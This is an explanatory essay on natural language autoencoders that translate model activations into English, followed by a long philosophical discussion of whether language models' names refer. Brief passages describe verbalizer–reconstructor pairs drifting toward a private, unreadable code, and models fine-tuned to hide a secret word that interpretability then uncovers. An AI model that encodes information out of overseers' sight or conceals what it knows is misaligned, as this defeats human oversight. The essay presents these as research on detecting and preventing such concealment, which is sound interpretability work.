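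1. The *verbalizer* receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a vector. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers put the vector there in place of the token's usual initial vector. The verbalizer then writes a few short passages.
2. The *reconstructor* reads this text and nothing else. It has only the layers up to the one that the vector came from. The researchers take the vector at its last token, apply a learned linear adjustment, and use the result as the rebuilt vector.

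Untrained copies can't do this. The verbalizer writes nonsense because it has never received a vector from a late layer as input. Training begins with a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 reads passages that break off at random points and writes what a model would probably be thinking about at the break. The researchers save the vector from the model under study at that same point. They then fine-tune the verbalizer to produce Claude's text from the vector, and the reconstructor to produce the vector from Claude's text. Claude never sees the vector, so its text is a guess based on the passage.

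Reinforcement learning then improves on these guesses. The verbalizer describes a vector, the reconstructor rebuilds it, and the verbalizer receives a reward that is higher the closer the two vectors are:

reward = −(distance between the original vector and the rebuilt one)²

In the version for openly available models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same vector, and the reconstructor turns each one back into a vector. If the squared distances between these reconstructions and the original are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, training makes descriptions like the first more likely and those like the third less likely. The reconstructor also learns to produce vectors closer to the original from the verbalizer's descriptions.

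The reward doesn't require readable English, so the two models could do well with a private code. In early experiments without the warm start, some verbalizers drifted into garbled text even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore subtract from the reward a penalty that grows as the verbalizer's next-word probabilities move away from those it had after the warm start. This seems to have worked, since paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French makes reconstruction only slightly worse, which would be surprising if the information were in a code.

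### How much of the vector comes back

The standard measure of success is the *fraction of variance explained*:

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from each vector to its rebuilt version) / (average squared distance from each vector to the mean vector)

A pair of models that always returned the mean vector would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. After the warm start, the score is usually 0.3 to 0.4. The fully trained pairs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated reached 0.6 to 0.8.

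In a made-up example where the vectors have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and 0.15 from their rebuilt versions, the score is 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. Because the score uses squared distances, a typical rebuilt vector is still about 55% as far from the original as the mean is (the square root of 0.3 is about 0.55). These descriptions are therefore not enough to recover the vectors exactly. The score also doesn't measure what share of the facts in a vector its description contains.

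The score alone doesn't show whether the missing part matters. For example, 70% of the variation might come from topic and style, 28% from details that no later layer uses, and 2% from the tags that distinguish Ann from Pete. A description that captures only topic and style would score 0.70, but the model could no longer identify who loves pie. Adding the tags would preserve everything the model needs, yet raise the score only to 0.72.

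Small parts of a vector sometimes matter this much. For example, the verbalizable part that Gurnee and colleagues identified is a small share of a vector but largely determines which concept the model reports. The fraction of variance explained is also an average over ordinary text, where most tokens aren't names, so a pair of models could score well and still do badly on people and places.

### From a rabbit to a mouse

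Editing a description shows whether its words correspond to anything the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The researchers put the activation vector at the line break into English, and the description mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

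They changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description, "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference:

change = vector rebuilt from the edited text − vector rebuilt from the original text

new vector = old vector + α × (length of old vector) × change / (length of change)

The edit is possible even though the reconstruction is imperfect, because subtracting one rebuilt vector from the other cancels any error they share, and the rest of the old vector stays in place. When α was 0.5 or more, making the added vector at least half as long as the original, "rabbit" disappeared from the model's completions, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

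The researchers also replaced the whole vector with the one rebuilt from the edited text, but this didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme. In the older Claude Haiku 3.5, they used an autoencoder for the layer where earlier work had located rhyme planning, and the same replacement consistently produced "mouse". Opus 4.6 may plan the rhyme mainly in a different layer or spread the plan over several tokens, so the vector they described may have held only part of the model's representation of the rabbit.

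### Names inside the descriptions

The rabbit in the couplet isn't a particular individual that the model knows about, so the experiment provides little evidence about names. When the text concerns particular people and things, the descriptions often name them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues quote a vector description that includes the claim that the text mentions "a Korean historical figure named Jungjong". Another description, of a text about Korean historical records, includes the title *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, which isn't in the text.

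Such errors are common. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, reports that in descriptions of Opus 4.6's vectors, claims about themes were right 64% of the time, but claims about entities only 28%. The verbalizer often names something related to the topic but absent from the text. An entity's name in the description therefore does not prove that the vector represents that entity.

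Much of the reconstruction may depend on quoting the text rather than describing anything. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) report that descriptions from Anthropic's openly available autoencoders have three paragraphs, the last about the token itself. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* cites earlier work in which removing the last paragraph ruined the reconstruction, while removing the other two barely affected it. The essay also reports that an autoencoder whose warm start used only last paragraphs scored 0.67, close to the 0.70 of a normal one. For a vector from the end of a name, the most useful part of the description is therefore likely to be a quotation of the name's last token.

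If a description includes a name, it doesn't also have to supply facts. The reconstructor is a copy of the original model, so when it reads "Diana, Princess of Wales", its own early layers gather facts about her, just as they do for the Eiffel Tower. Her name alone might rebuild much of her vector. That would fit Mill's view of names better than Frege's or Russell's. The description "the princess named Diana" wouldn't help a descriptivist, because it is circular in the same way as "the man to whom people attribute the proof".

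A description that leaves out Diana's name may still include someone else's. "The first wife of Prince Charles" contains a name, and replacing "Prince Charles" with "the eldest son of Elizabeth II" introduces another. The reconstructor could also work out whom the description fits and then form the vector it would have formed from the name, much as models get from "the singer of 'Superstition'" to Stevie Wonder. Reconstructing Diana's vector from a description without names would therefore show that the description leads to her vector, but not that the vector consists of the facts in the description.

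Researchers could separate the effect of Diana's name from the effect of the facts about her by rebuilding the vector from three texts: one with only her name, one with only facts about her, and one that combines her name with facts about somebody else. They could then put each rebuilt vector into the model and ask it questions about the person. If the third text led to answers about Diana, the answers would depend mostly on her name, whereas answers about the other person would support descriptivism.

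### The country whose capital is Baghdad

An experiment from October 2026 comes closer to a count of how often descriptions contain names. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, combined the vectors of three words and had a verbalizer describe the result. For example, they could compute

vector for "Greece" + vector for "Baghdad" − vector for "Athens"

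Athens is to Greece as Baghdad is to Iraq, so the description should mention Iraq, even though the three words combined are Athens, Greece and Baghdad. The researchers tested four models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters on about 30,000 such combinations. Many involve cities, countries and states, while others involve ordinary words, such as verbs and their past tenses. The table shows how often the descriptions contained each word when the vectors came from the words themselves.

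| Word | In the example | Share of descriptions that contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracted word | Athens | almost none |
| First added word | Greece | 27–34% |
| Second added word | Baghdad | 45–78% |
| Word that completes the analogy | Iraq | 80–87% |

The verbalizer is a full language model and could infer Iraq from Baghdad by itself. To check for this, the researchers looked only at cases in which the vector for the second added word never produced the target when verbalized alone. The combined vector still produced the target in 77% to 82% of descriptions, so the other two words must have contributed.

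This result modestly supports the descriptive view. The combined vector works like the description "the country whose capital is Baghdad", and it is close enough to the vector for "Iraq" to get the same name. However, the evidence comes from counting words in the descriptions, and many different vectors could lead the verbalizer to write "Iraq". Some of them might not make the original model behave as though the text were about Iraq.

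Another worry is that a verbalizer may mostly reproduce the text around the token. This would explain why the descriptions contain names that are usually in the text too. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) examines models fine-tuned to hint at a secret word, such as "moon", without ever saying it. The descriptions contained the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions, although the verbalizer might have guessed it from hints in the text.

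Blasi Núñez and colleagues used prompts that gave no hints about the secret word. They subtracted the original model's vector from the fine-tuned model's vector at the same token and verbalized the difference. For most of the fine-tuned models, some descriptions named the secret word, often at tokens before the user's prompt began. Copying can't explain this, so the verbalizer must be able to extract some content from the vector. But these secrets are common nouns, and copying could still explain why a description of Diana's vector contains a name that appears in the text.

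### Identifying a state without explaining it

Even an excellent reconstruction wouldn't show that the description is true. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) consider a description with two clauses. The first states that the vector occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the first clause to find the right vector, in which case deleting the second would leave the score unchanged. Replacing the second with a false clause, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstructed vector. Neither result depends on what the model is actually doing.

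They compare this with Kripke's distinction between fixing a term's referent and giving its meaning. "The state where Dallas is" and "the Lone Star State" both identify Texas. If a model has to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, only the first phrase helps explain how it arrives at Austin. A reconstructor that recovered only "Texas" from either phrase would give both the same score.

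*How robust are natural language autoencoders* supports this argument with an experiment. The researchers trained two autoencoders for Qwen2.5-7B, and for one of them they told Claude to write only false statements in the warm-start texts. After reinforcement learning, that autoencoder did almost as well at reconstruction as the normal one, scoring 0.68 compared with 0.70. But only 0.7% of its claims about the text were accurate, compared with 7.6% for the normal one. Both accuracy figures are far below those for Opus 4.6, so part of the problem may be the small model and training set.

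The essay's explanation is that the false texts still got some things right. Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly, and its invented claims tended to stay close to the topic. This is a difficulty for the cluster theory, because a text whose claims are almost all false can still lead to the right vector. The scoring rule could account for this only by giving nearly all the weight to the quoted token.

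Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence to the contrary. They deleted individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims did more damage on average than deleting false ones, but deleting false claims that were on topic also did more damage than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld take this as a sign that the score measures closeness to the right vector rather than truth, though true claims tend to be closer. The deleted claims were also all about the text, not about what the model was doing with it.

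Interventions provide the best reply. The rabbit experiment shows that changing a word in the description can change what the model writes, but the edit may simply have promoted the word "mouse". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and the model nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the difference at one token of the prompt. The model gave odd numbers much more often than when they steered with a random vector. The edited text didn't contain the answer, so the edit must have changed something that the answer depended on.

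Šekrst and Geld accept this result but point out that the evidence comes from the steering, not the reconstruction score. They also note that the model might react to the added direction as it would to a prompt announcing a penalty, whatever the original vector represented. They suggest testing the clauses of a description in the same way. If editing a clause doesn't change the rebuilt vector, the score doesn't support that clause. If it does, researchers can steer the model with the difference and see whether it behaves as the clause implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already do something close to this, since they treat descriptions as hypotheses and check them by other methods.

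False claims about people raise the same problem. "Diana, the second wife of Prince Charles" might reconstruct Diana's vector about as well as a correct description, because both contain her name. Reconstruction would then show which vector the text identifies, but not whether the text is true or whether the model represents it as true.

### Writers whose names the model never sees

A vector can contain information about a person even when the text gives no name for a verbalizer to repeat, as with the author of an anonymous blog post. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) tested whether descriptions of Qwen3-8B's vectors reveal the age group of a blog's author, when a book was written, or the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. They asked Qwen3-8B these questions with 32 different wordings, giving it either the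 text or descriptions of its own vectors from four to eight random places in the text. With nearly every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions. The vectors therefore contain facts about the writer that the model doesn't reliably state when asked. This may apply mainly to weaker models, since the much more capable Claude Opus 4.8 did far better than Qwen3-8B from the text alone.

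Longer training doesn't always make descriptions more useful for such questions. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* reports that descriptions generally become more informative as reconstruction improves. Bazzani and Mossing found this in all their tests during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, the descriptions became less informative about a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving. The period may be less useful for reconstructing a vector than whatever replaced it in the descriptions.

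They also improved the method by giving the verbalizer vectors from 28 layers instead of one, along with a weighted combination of vectors from earlier tokens. For the last 50 training steps, they rewarded true claims about the text and penalised false ones, which made the descriptions considerably more accurate. Applying this reward throughout training made the descriptions vague. The improved version did better on most tests, but not at revealing an author's age or whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Whether the hint caused the error is the kind of causal question Šekrst and Geld have in mind. Bazzani and Mossing suspect that a vector may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint.

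The facts about unnamed writers describe them without using names, as a descriptivist would want, but they are far too general to identify anyone. Thousands of people in the same age group have written blogs. As in Kripke's Feynman example, the model's description fits many people, although its information comes from one person's writing.

The facts can also be wrong. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian to messages in English. Descriptions of the vectors suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker because of spurious cues, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues traced the problem to training data that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. If one of these users spoke no Russian, the description "a native Russian speaker" would have fitted millions of other people but not that user. It would still be natural to say that the model was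 wrong about that user, since it was responding to that user's message.

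## Peano: what a name refers to when the associated facts are wrong

Many people's only belief about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he discovered the Peano axioms, a short list of principles about the natural numbers, such as that every number has a successor. In *Naming and Necessity*, Kripke pointed out that Richard Dedekind had found these axioms first, so this case is real, unlike the story about Gödel and Schmidt. If "Peano" referred to whoever fits what these people believe, they would be talking about Dedekind. Kripke thought it obvious that they are talking about Peano and have a false belief about him.

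Suppose a language model writes "Peano was the first to state the axioms of arithmetic". This could be a false statement about Peano, as it would be if a person wrote it. It could be a true statement about Dedekind, if the associated facts determine what the name refers to. Or the name might refer to nobody, because the model only produces strings that look like sentences. Most of the recent debate is about this last possibility, which hardly arises for human speakers.

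### Ants and a text message

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use a version of the example in which Peano gets the credit for Gödel's proof. Luke, a logic student who has never heard of Peano, reads in a one-sentence article that Peano proved in 1931 that arithmetic is incomplete. He texts the sentence to a friend. Ants crawling through the sand happen to form the same words. The ants' pattern means nothing, but Luke's message is false. The message would be true if his "Peano" referred to Gödel, so the name must refer to Peano.

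Luke couldn't tell Peano from Gödel, and his only substantial belief about Peano is false, so knowledge of Peano can't distinguish Luke from the ants. Mandelkern and Linzen think the difference is that Luke's use of the name goes back through the article and earlier speakers to Peano himself. Philosophers call this kind of view *externalism* because it makes reference depend partly on things outside the speaker's mind.

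The philosopher Hilary Putnam made a similar point about the word "water". He imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers has the chemical composition XYZ instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knew chemistry, speakers on both had the same beliefs about what they called "water". But the word referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth, because those were the liquids people had been using it for.

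A common argument that language models can't refer to things is that they receive only text, and the form of a word doesn't reveal what it stands for. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that people had already used the words in that text to refer to things, and that this history can determine what a word refers to even if the word's user has no access to it. Luke, for example, is wrong about whom his use of "Peano" traces back to. If they are right, a model's use of "Peano" would still refer to Peano even if its vectors associated the name with all of Gödel's achievements and none of Peano's.

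Mandelkern and Linzen claim only that a name's history may be enough. The model must also belong to the community that uses the name, which might require some kind of intention. This might be an implicit intention to use words as other people do, which even a child has. It can't be an intention to talk about whoever fits one's beliefs, because Luke would then refer to Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether a model can intend to use words as others do. They compare models with Izzy, an imaginary person who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber and learned language from a screen. Most people would presumably accept that Izzy can refer to Peano. The example answers the worry about isolation well, but it doesn't show that a model can have the required intention, because Izzy is human and presumably has intentions.

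### Can training replace an intention?

Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, argues that names in a model's output refer even if models have no mental states. Kripke required someone who picks up a name to intend to keep its reference. Koch thinks this requirement is meant to keep later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. In Koch's view, people need the intention when they learn the name, but after that it is enough that they don't decide to use the name differently. Koch argues that training also keeps later uses in line with earlier ones, because it makes the model use names as the training texts do, and so the names keep the reference they have in those texts.

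Koch also adapts a rival theory from Gareth Evans, on which a name refers to the main source of the information that speakers associate with it. That information can be false of the referent, as long as the referent is its source. Koch suggests that for a model, the information could be statistics about the words that surround a name in the training texts. Most of the text around "Peano" presumably comes from Peano's life and work. Even the mistake about the axioms exists because people named them after him.

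Two critics reject Koch's claim that models use words in "just the same way" as their training texts do. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, points out that people don't seem to learn words from statistics about large collections of text. A person can also call a beach ball red because they see it, which a model without perception can't do. Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that training uses texts only as data about sequences of words. Someone counting how often "and" occurs in philosophy books would use them in the same way, and what Kant meant by his sentences wouldn't matter to the count.

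Green's differences are real, but Koch needs only the reference of a name to stay the same, and people can pass on a name without having seen its bearer. Wheeler's comparison is harder to answer. But we would learn almost nothing about the books' subject from the number of "and"s in them, while a model's use of "Peano" depends in detail on what people wrote when referring to Peano. That seems to be enough continuity if a mechanism can replace an intention at all. Koch's argument that it can relies on a view about why Kripke required an intention, and someone who thinks that reference has to be intentional needn't accept it.

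Both critics agree with Koch that the names refer. Wheeler attributes this to the designers' intentions. A thermostat has no intentions, but its display can be true or false because someone designed it to show the temperature. Similarly, ChatGPT's designers meant it to produce true and relevant sentences. Lederman and Mahowald, in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, raise a problem for this kind of explanation. If one team built a model to measure the probability of sentences and another built the same model as a chatbot, only the chatbot's output would be meaningful, which seems odd.

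Green relies on what the philosopher J. L. Austin called a *phatic act*, which means uttering words as words of a particular language, following its grammar. Someone can say "Mbwa anabweka" ("The dog is barking") knowing only that it is a Swahili noun followed by a verb, and what they say is still true if the dog is barking. Dust that settles into the same letters, by contrast, contains no words. Green argues that models are sensitive enough to grammar to perform phatic acts, so all their words have their usual meanings, including words like "if" and "some" that don't name anything.

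But sensitivity to grammar can't connect "Peano" with Peano in particular, because "Dedekind" fits into the same places in a sentence. The connection must come from "Peano" already belonging to a vocabulary in which it names him. To explain why a model's output belongs to that vocabulary, Green would probably have to say something about where the model got its words.

### What history doesn't explain

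Ostertag, in *Language Models and Externalism*, argues that a word's history doesn't explain its reference even when a person uses it. To explain why one thing is the case rather than another, we have to cite a relevant difference between them. H₂O was part of the history of "water" on Earth and XYZ wasn't, which helps explain why the word doesn't refer to XYZ. But oxygen was present whenever H₂O was, so the same history can't explain why "water" doesn't refer to oxygen. Similarly, every event that involved Peano also involved his head, so something else must make the name refer to the whole man.

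A natural reply is that the people who introduced the name meant the whole man, and that Luke and the model both inherit that reference. This requires an intention at the start of the chain but not in the model. Ostertag would object that, for Kripke, every later link needs an intention too. He accepts that models' words would refer if models could have such intentions, or if reference didn't require deferring to earlier speakers, but he doubts either condition holds. So the dispute again depends on whether training can do for models what intentions do for people.

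In *On the referential capacity of language models*, Baggio and Murphy argue as internalists, who explain meaning by what goes on in speakers' minds. They object that externalism suits names and words like "water" but little else, because it is hard to say what "democracy" traces back to, or which place a model's "here" refers to. They also follow Strawson in holding that only people refer, not words. On this view, Luke's message and the ants' pattern give a reader the same data, and they differ in what the reader infers about their origins.

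Baggio and Murphy still want to call a model's biography of Peano false where it is false. They suggest that if a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, its text is *about* Peano, although neither the model nor its words refer to him. This concedes much of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted, since a text that is about Peano and wrong about him is quite unlike a pattern that ants trace by accident. Baggio and Murphy also think that a model trained only on photographs of accidental ant trails would obviously be of no philosophical interest. But an externalist would agree that such a model's words don't refer, because nothing connects the trails to Peano.

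### The argument that models' outputs are meaningless

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have meaning only if someone produces them with certain intentions, and that models can't have these intentions. In one of their examples, Sita sees something stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and will naturally take her to mean that, but what she said is still false because she meant the animal.

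They think that every word needs this kind of intention, since any string of letters could have meant something else and a speaker has to choose one set of conventions. If a model has no such intentions, its "Peano" refers to nobody. Readers give the output an *ersatz* meaning by pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and they can learn a lot from this.

The intentions don't have to be conscious. For Hattiangadi and Schoubye, an implicit belief about what words mean consists of internal units that correspond to things and vary systematically with them. An implicit intention consists of connections from such units to what the speaker says. Whether a model meets these conditions depends on what happens inside it, which they describe partly incorrectly. They claim that "bat" gets the same vector whatever it means, and that a model has one vector for all people called Muhammad, but this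 is true only of the initial vectors. Mandelkern and Linzen cite work on BERT in which the vectors for different senses of a word form separate clusters, and Sakata and colleagues found the same for the country and the US state called Georgia.

Such results weaken the argument that a model can't settle which bat it is writing about. But Hattiangadi and Schoubye also argue that models learn only about sequences of tokens, which these results don't refute. On that view, even the neuron for Obama in Qwen2.5-7B tracks patterns in text rather than Obama himself.

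They support this with an imaginary language, English\*, which has the same grammar as English but very different meanings. If its speakers had produced the same texts, a model trained on them would have the same weights and give the same outputs. Hattiangadi and Schoubye conclude that models respond to statistical properties of text and not to whether it is intelligible. But speakers of English\* would understand the texts, so the example changes what the texts mean without making them unintelligible. An externalist can also accept the example and compare it with Twin Earth. The two models would be the same inside, but their words would refer to different things because of their different histories.

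### Marion Starlight

It is harder to explain reference as inherited when a model invents a name. Lederman and Mahowald first defend the idea that a model could be like a library or a photocopier, which passes on what people have written without having beliefs or intentions. If a page of a biography of Shakespeare falls into a faulty copier, the copy still refers to Shakespeare. They argue that even a model's new sentences can inherit meaning in a similar way. The individual words come from the training texts, and so does the model's ability to combine them intelligibly, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

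Lederman and Mahowald then asked GPT-4 to choose a real historical figure, make up a new name for that person and state some facts. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who was born in the 18th century, wrote a famous pamphlet against the French monarchy, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and was executed during the Thermidorian Reaction. The name plausibly refers to Robespierre, but the model can't have inherited that reference from anyone who had used the name for him. They also suggest asking a model to draw a new picture out of text characters and name its parts, which nobody could have referred to before because they didn't exist.

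Human intentions might still explain the reference at some other stage, but Lederman and Mahowald find problems with each proposal:

- **People who give feedback during training.** Models without this training also seem to produce meaningful text, and could probably do the same task.
- **The user.** The user may intend the new name to refer to whoever the text describes. But if a random process happened to produce the same prompt, the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre.
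- **The reader.** They consider this the most promising proposal, but it may count too much as meaningful. Suppose that a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" on nights before it rains. An English speaker could learn about the weather from the frog, although it would not be using the English word.

Lederman and Mahowald suggest that models may have intentions of their own. According to *interpretationism*, a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behaviour well. The system doesn't have to be conscious or have any particular internal structure. If GPT-4 has intentions in this sense, it can introduce a name much as a person does. But interpretationism is controversial, and someone who rejects it can still deny that "Marion Starlight" refers to anyone.

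Marion Starlight is also the most favourable example for descriptivists. Kripke accepted that a description can fix a name's referent when someone introduces the name, as with Neptune, and Koch thinks a model could in principle introduce a name this way. In this text, only the stated facts point to Robespierre. But most of them also fit his ally Saint-Just, who served on the same committee and died on the same day. If the name refers only to Robespierre, that may be because GPT-4 had selected him before it made up the name.

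Researchers with access to a model's vectors could look for such a choice by checking whether the vector at "Starlight" resembles vectors for Robespierre more than vectors for Saint-Just, and whether replacing the information in that vector changes the facts the model then gives. Positive results would be evidence that the model had picked out Robespierre. This evidence would help show what the name refers to if a model's choice can serve as a speaker's intention does, which Koch's critics dispute.

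### Grounding a vector by its function

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière ask how the vectors themselves, rather than the words in the output, can represent things in the world. They propose that an internal state does so if it meets two conditions. It must carry information about the thing, perhaps through a long chain of other people's testimony, and evolution, learning or training must have selected it because carrying this information was useful. The system doesn't have to be conscious or understand language.

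Text meets the need for information because the people who wrote it were in contact with the world. The argument for selection relies mainly on fine-tuning, which can reward a model for accurate answers. If a state helps the model answer questions about Peano correctly, fine-tuning tends to preserve it for that reason. A more tentative argument is that predicting text is sometimes enough. For example, models trained only to predict legal moves in a board game develop states that track the positions on the board. Adding a camera or a robot body isn't enough to ground a model's states, because the states still need the right history of learning.

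This theory makes the model's internal states directly relevant. Besides using probes and interventions, researchers would have to find out why training produced those states, for instance by comparing versions of the model saved at different points in training.

The theory can also explain how a model could be wrong about Peano. If a state's function is to help the model answer questions about Peano, the state would still be about him when it led the model to credit him with Dedekind's discovery. But training rewards answers that someone judges to be accurate, so if all the judges share the mistake about the axioms, training will reward it. The state might then have the function of tracking what people believe about Peano rather than facts about him. Coelho Mollo and Millière also take seriously the possibility that a model's states have "alien" contents that don't match human concepts,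 in which case perhaps none of them represents exactly Peano.

### What descriptivists can still say

A descriptivist can agree that "Peano" refers to Peano and propose a different description. According to *causal descriptivism*, speakers associate the name with something like "the person at the start of the chain of uses from which I got this name". Peano fits this description no matter who discovered the axioms. The description also avoids the circularity of "the man to whom people attribute the axioms", as long as we can describe the chain without assuming that the name refers to Peano.

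Kripke knew of this reply and credited the philosopher Robert Nozick with the point that any successful theory of reference makes some form of descriptivism trivially true. If the theory states the conditions a name's referent must meet, "the thing that meets those conditions" describes the referent. But this descriptivism is interesting only if speakers use the description, and most have never thought about chains of communication.

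The philosopher Frank Jackson defends descriptivism by arguing that speakers can associate a description with a name without being able to state it. When people learn that Dedekind found the axioms first, they stop saying that Peano discovered them, but they don't conclude that they had been using "Peano" as a name for Dedekind. They can make similar judgements about many imaginary cases, so they must be following some pattern that a description can express. On this view, Kripke's examples help reveal which descriptions people use rather than refute descriptivism. If speakers in Hong Kong do judge the Gödel case differently, a descriptivist can say that they associate a different description with the name.

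Koch mentions a related argument by Jens Kipper and Zeynep Soysal that a version of descriptivism follows from assumptions its critics share. They hold that a causal chain determines what a name refers to only if the speaker intends to refer to whatever the chain connects them to, because a speaker can decide at any time to use the name for something else. Koch replies that this shows only that a contrary intention can break the chain, not that a speaker needs a supporting intention every time they use the name.

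There is a similar reply to Jackson. People can judge whether a banknote is genuine in many imaginary cases, but it is genuine because of who issued it, not because they can tell. In the same way, speakers may be good at working out that "Peano" refers to Peano without their judgements making it so. If the chain already leads to Peano, it isn't clear what a description of the chain adds. A causal descriptivist would answer that the chain matters only because speakers treat it as mattering, since otherwise it would be no more relevant than any other causal connection. That answer also addresses Ostertag's problem with oxygen, because a description can specify what kind of thing the name stands for.

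We could test whether a language model has the same dispositions. If a prompt gives it good evidence that Dedekind found the axioms first, a capable model should withdraw the claim that Peano discovered them and keep its other claims about Peano. This would be weak evidence that the model follows a causal description, because it has learned from texts by people who revise their claims in this way and could imitate them without representing a chain of uses. A better test would use invented names with complicated histories, such as two babies switched after being named, and look inside the model for whatever determines its answers.

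### Guiding a name and fixing its referent

Facts *guide* a model's use of a name if they influence what it writes when it uses the name. They *fix* the name's referent if the name refers to a particular person because those facts are true of that person. Luke's one belief about Peano guides nearly everything he says about him, but it doesn't fix the name's referent. If it did, Luke would be talking about Gödel rather than Peano.

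Internal evidence bears directly on whether facts guide a model's use of a name. Suppose that researchers could edit a model, more thoroughly than anyone has managed with the Eiffel Tower, so that it replaced everything it associates with "Peano" with facts about Dedekind. If it then wrote that Peano was a German mathematician born in Brunswick, the new facts would clearly be guiding its output. But this wouldn't settle whom the name refers to:

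| View | What "Peano" refers to after the edit |
|---|---|
| The cluster theory | Dedekind, because the facts are true of him |
| Reference through the history of the word | Peano, about whom the model is now mostly wrong |
| Evans's theory, as Koch adapts it | Perhaps Dedekind, because most of the information now comes from him |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nobody |

Supporters of all four views could agree about every vector and every sentence the model produces and still disagree about what reference requires, so another probe or intervention can't settle the question. The two views that might give Dedekind as the answer do so for different reasons, since information can come from someone without being true of them.

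Evidence from inside a model can still help show what a name refers to if reference requires something internal. If it requires implicit intentions, researchers can look for the units and connections that Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe. If it requires states with a certain function, they can investigate what those states do and how training produced them. But if externalists are right about Twin Earth, even a complete account of a model's internal states would not settle what a name refers to. Two identical models could have learned from identical texts about two different men called Peano, and each model's "Peano" would refer to the man its own texts were about.
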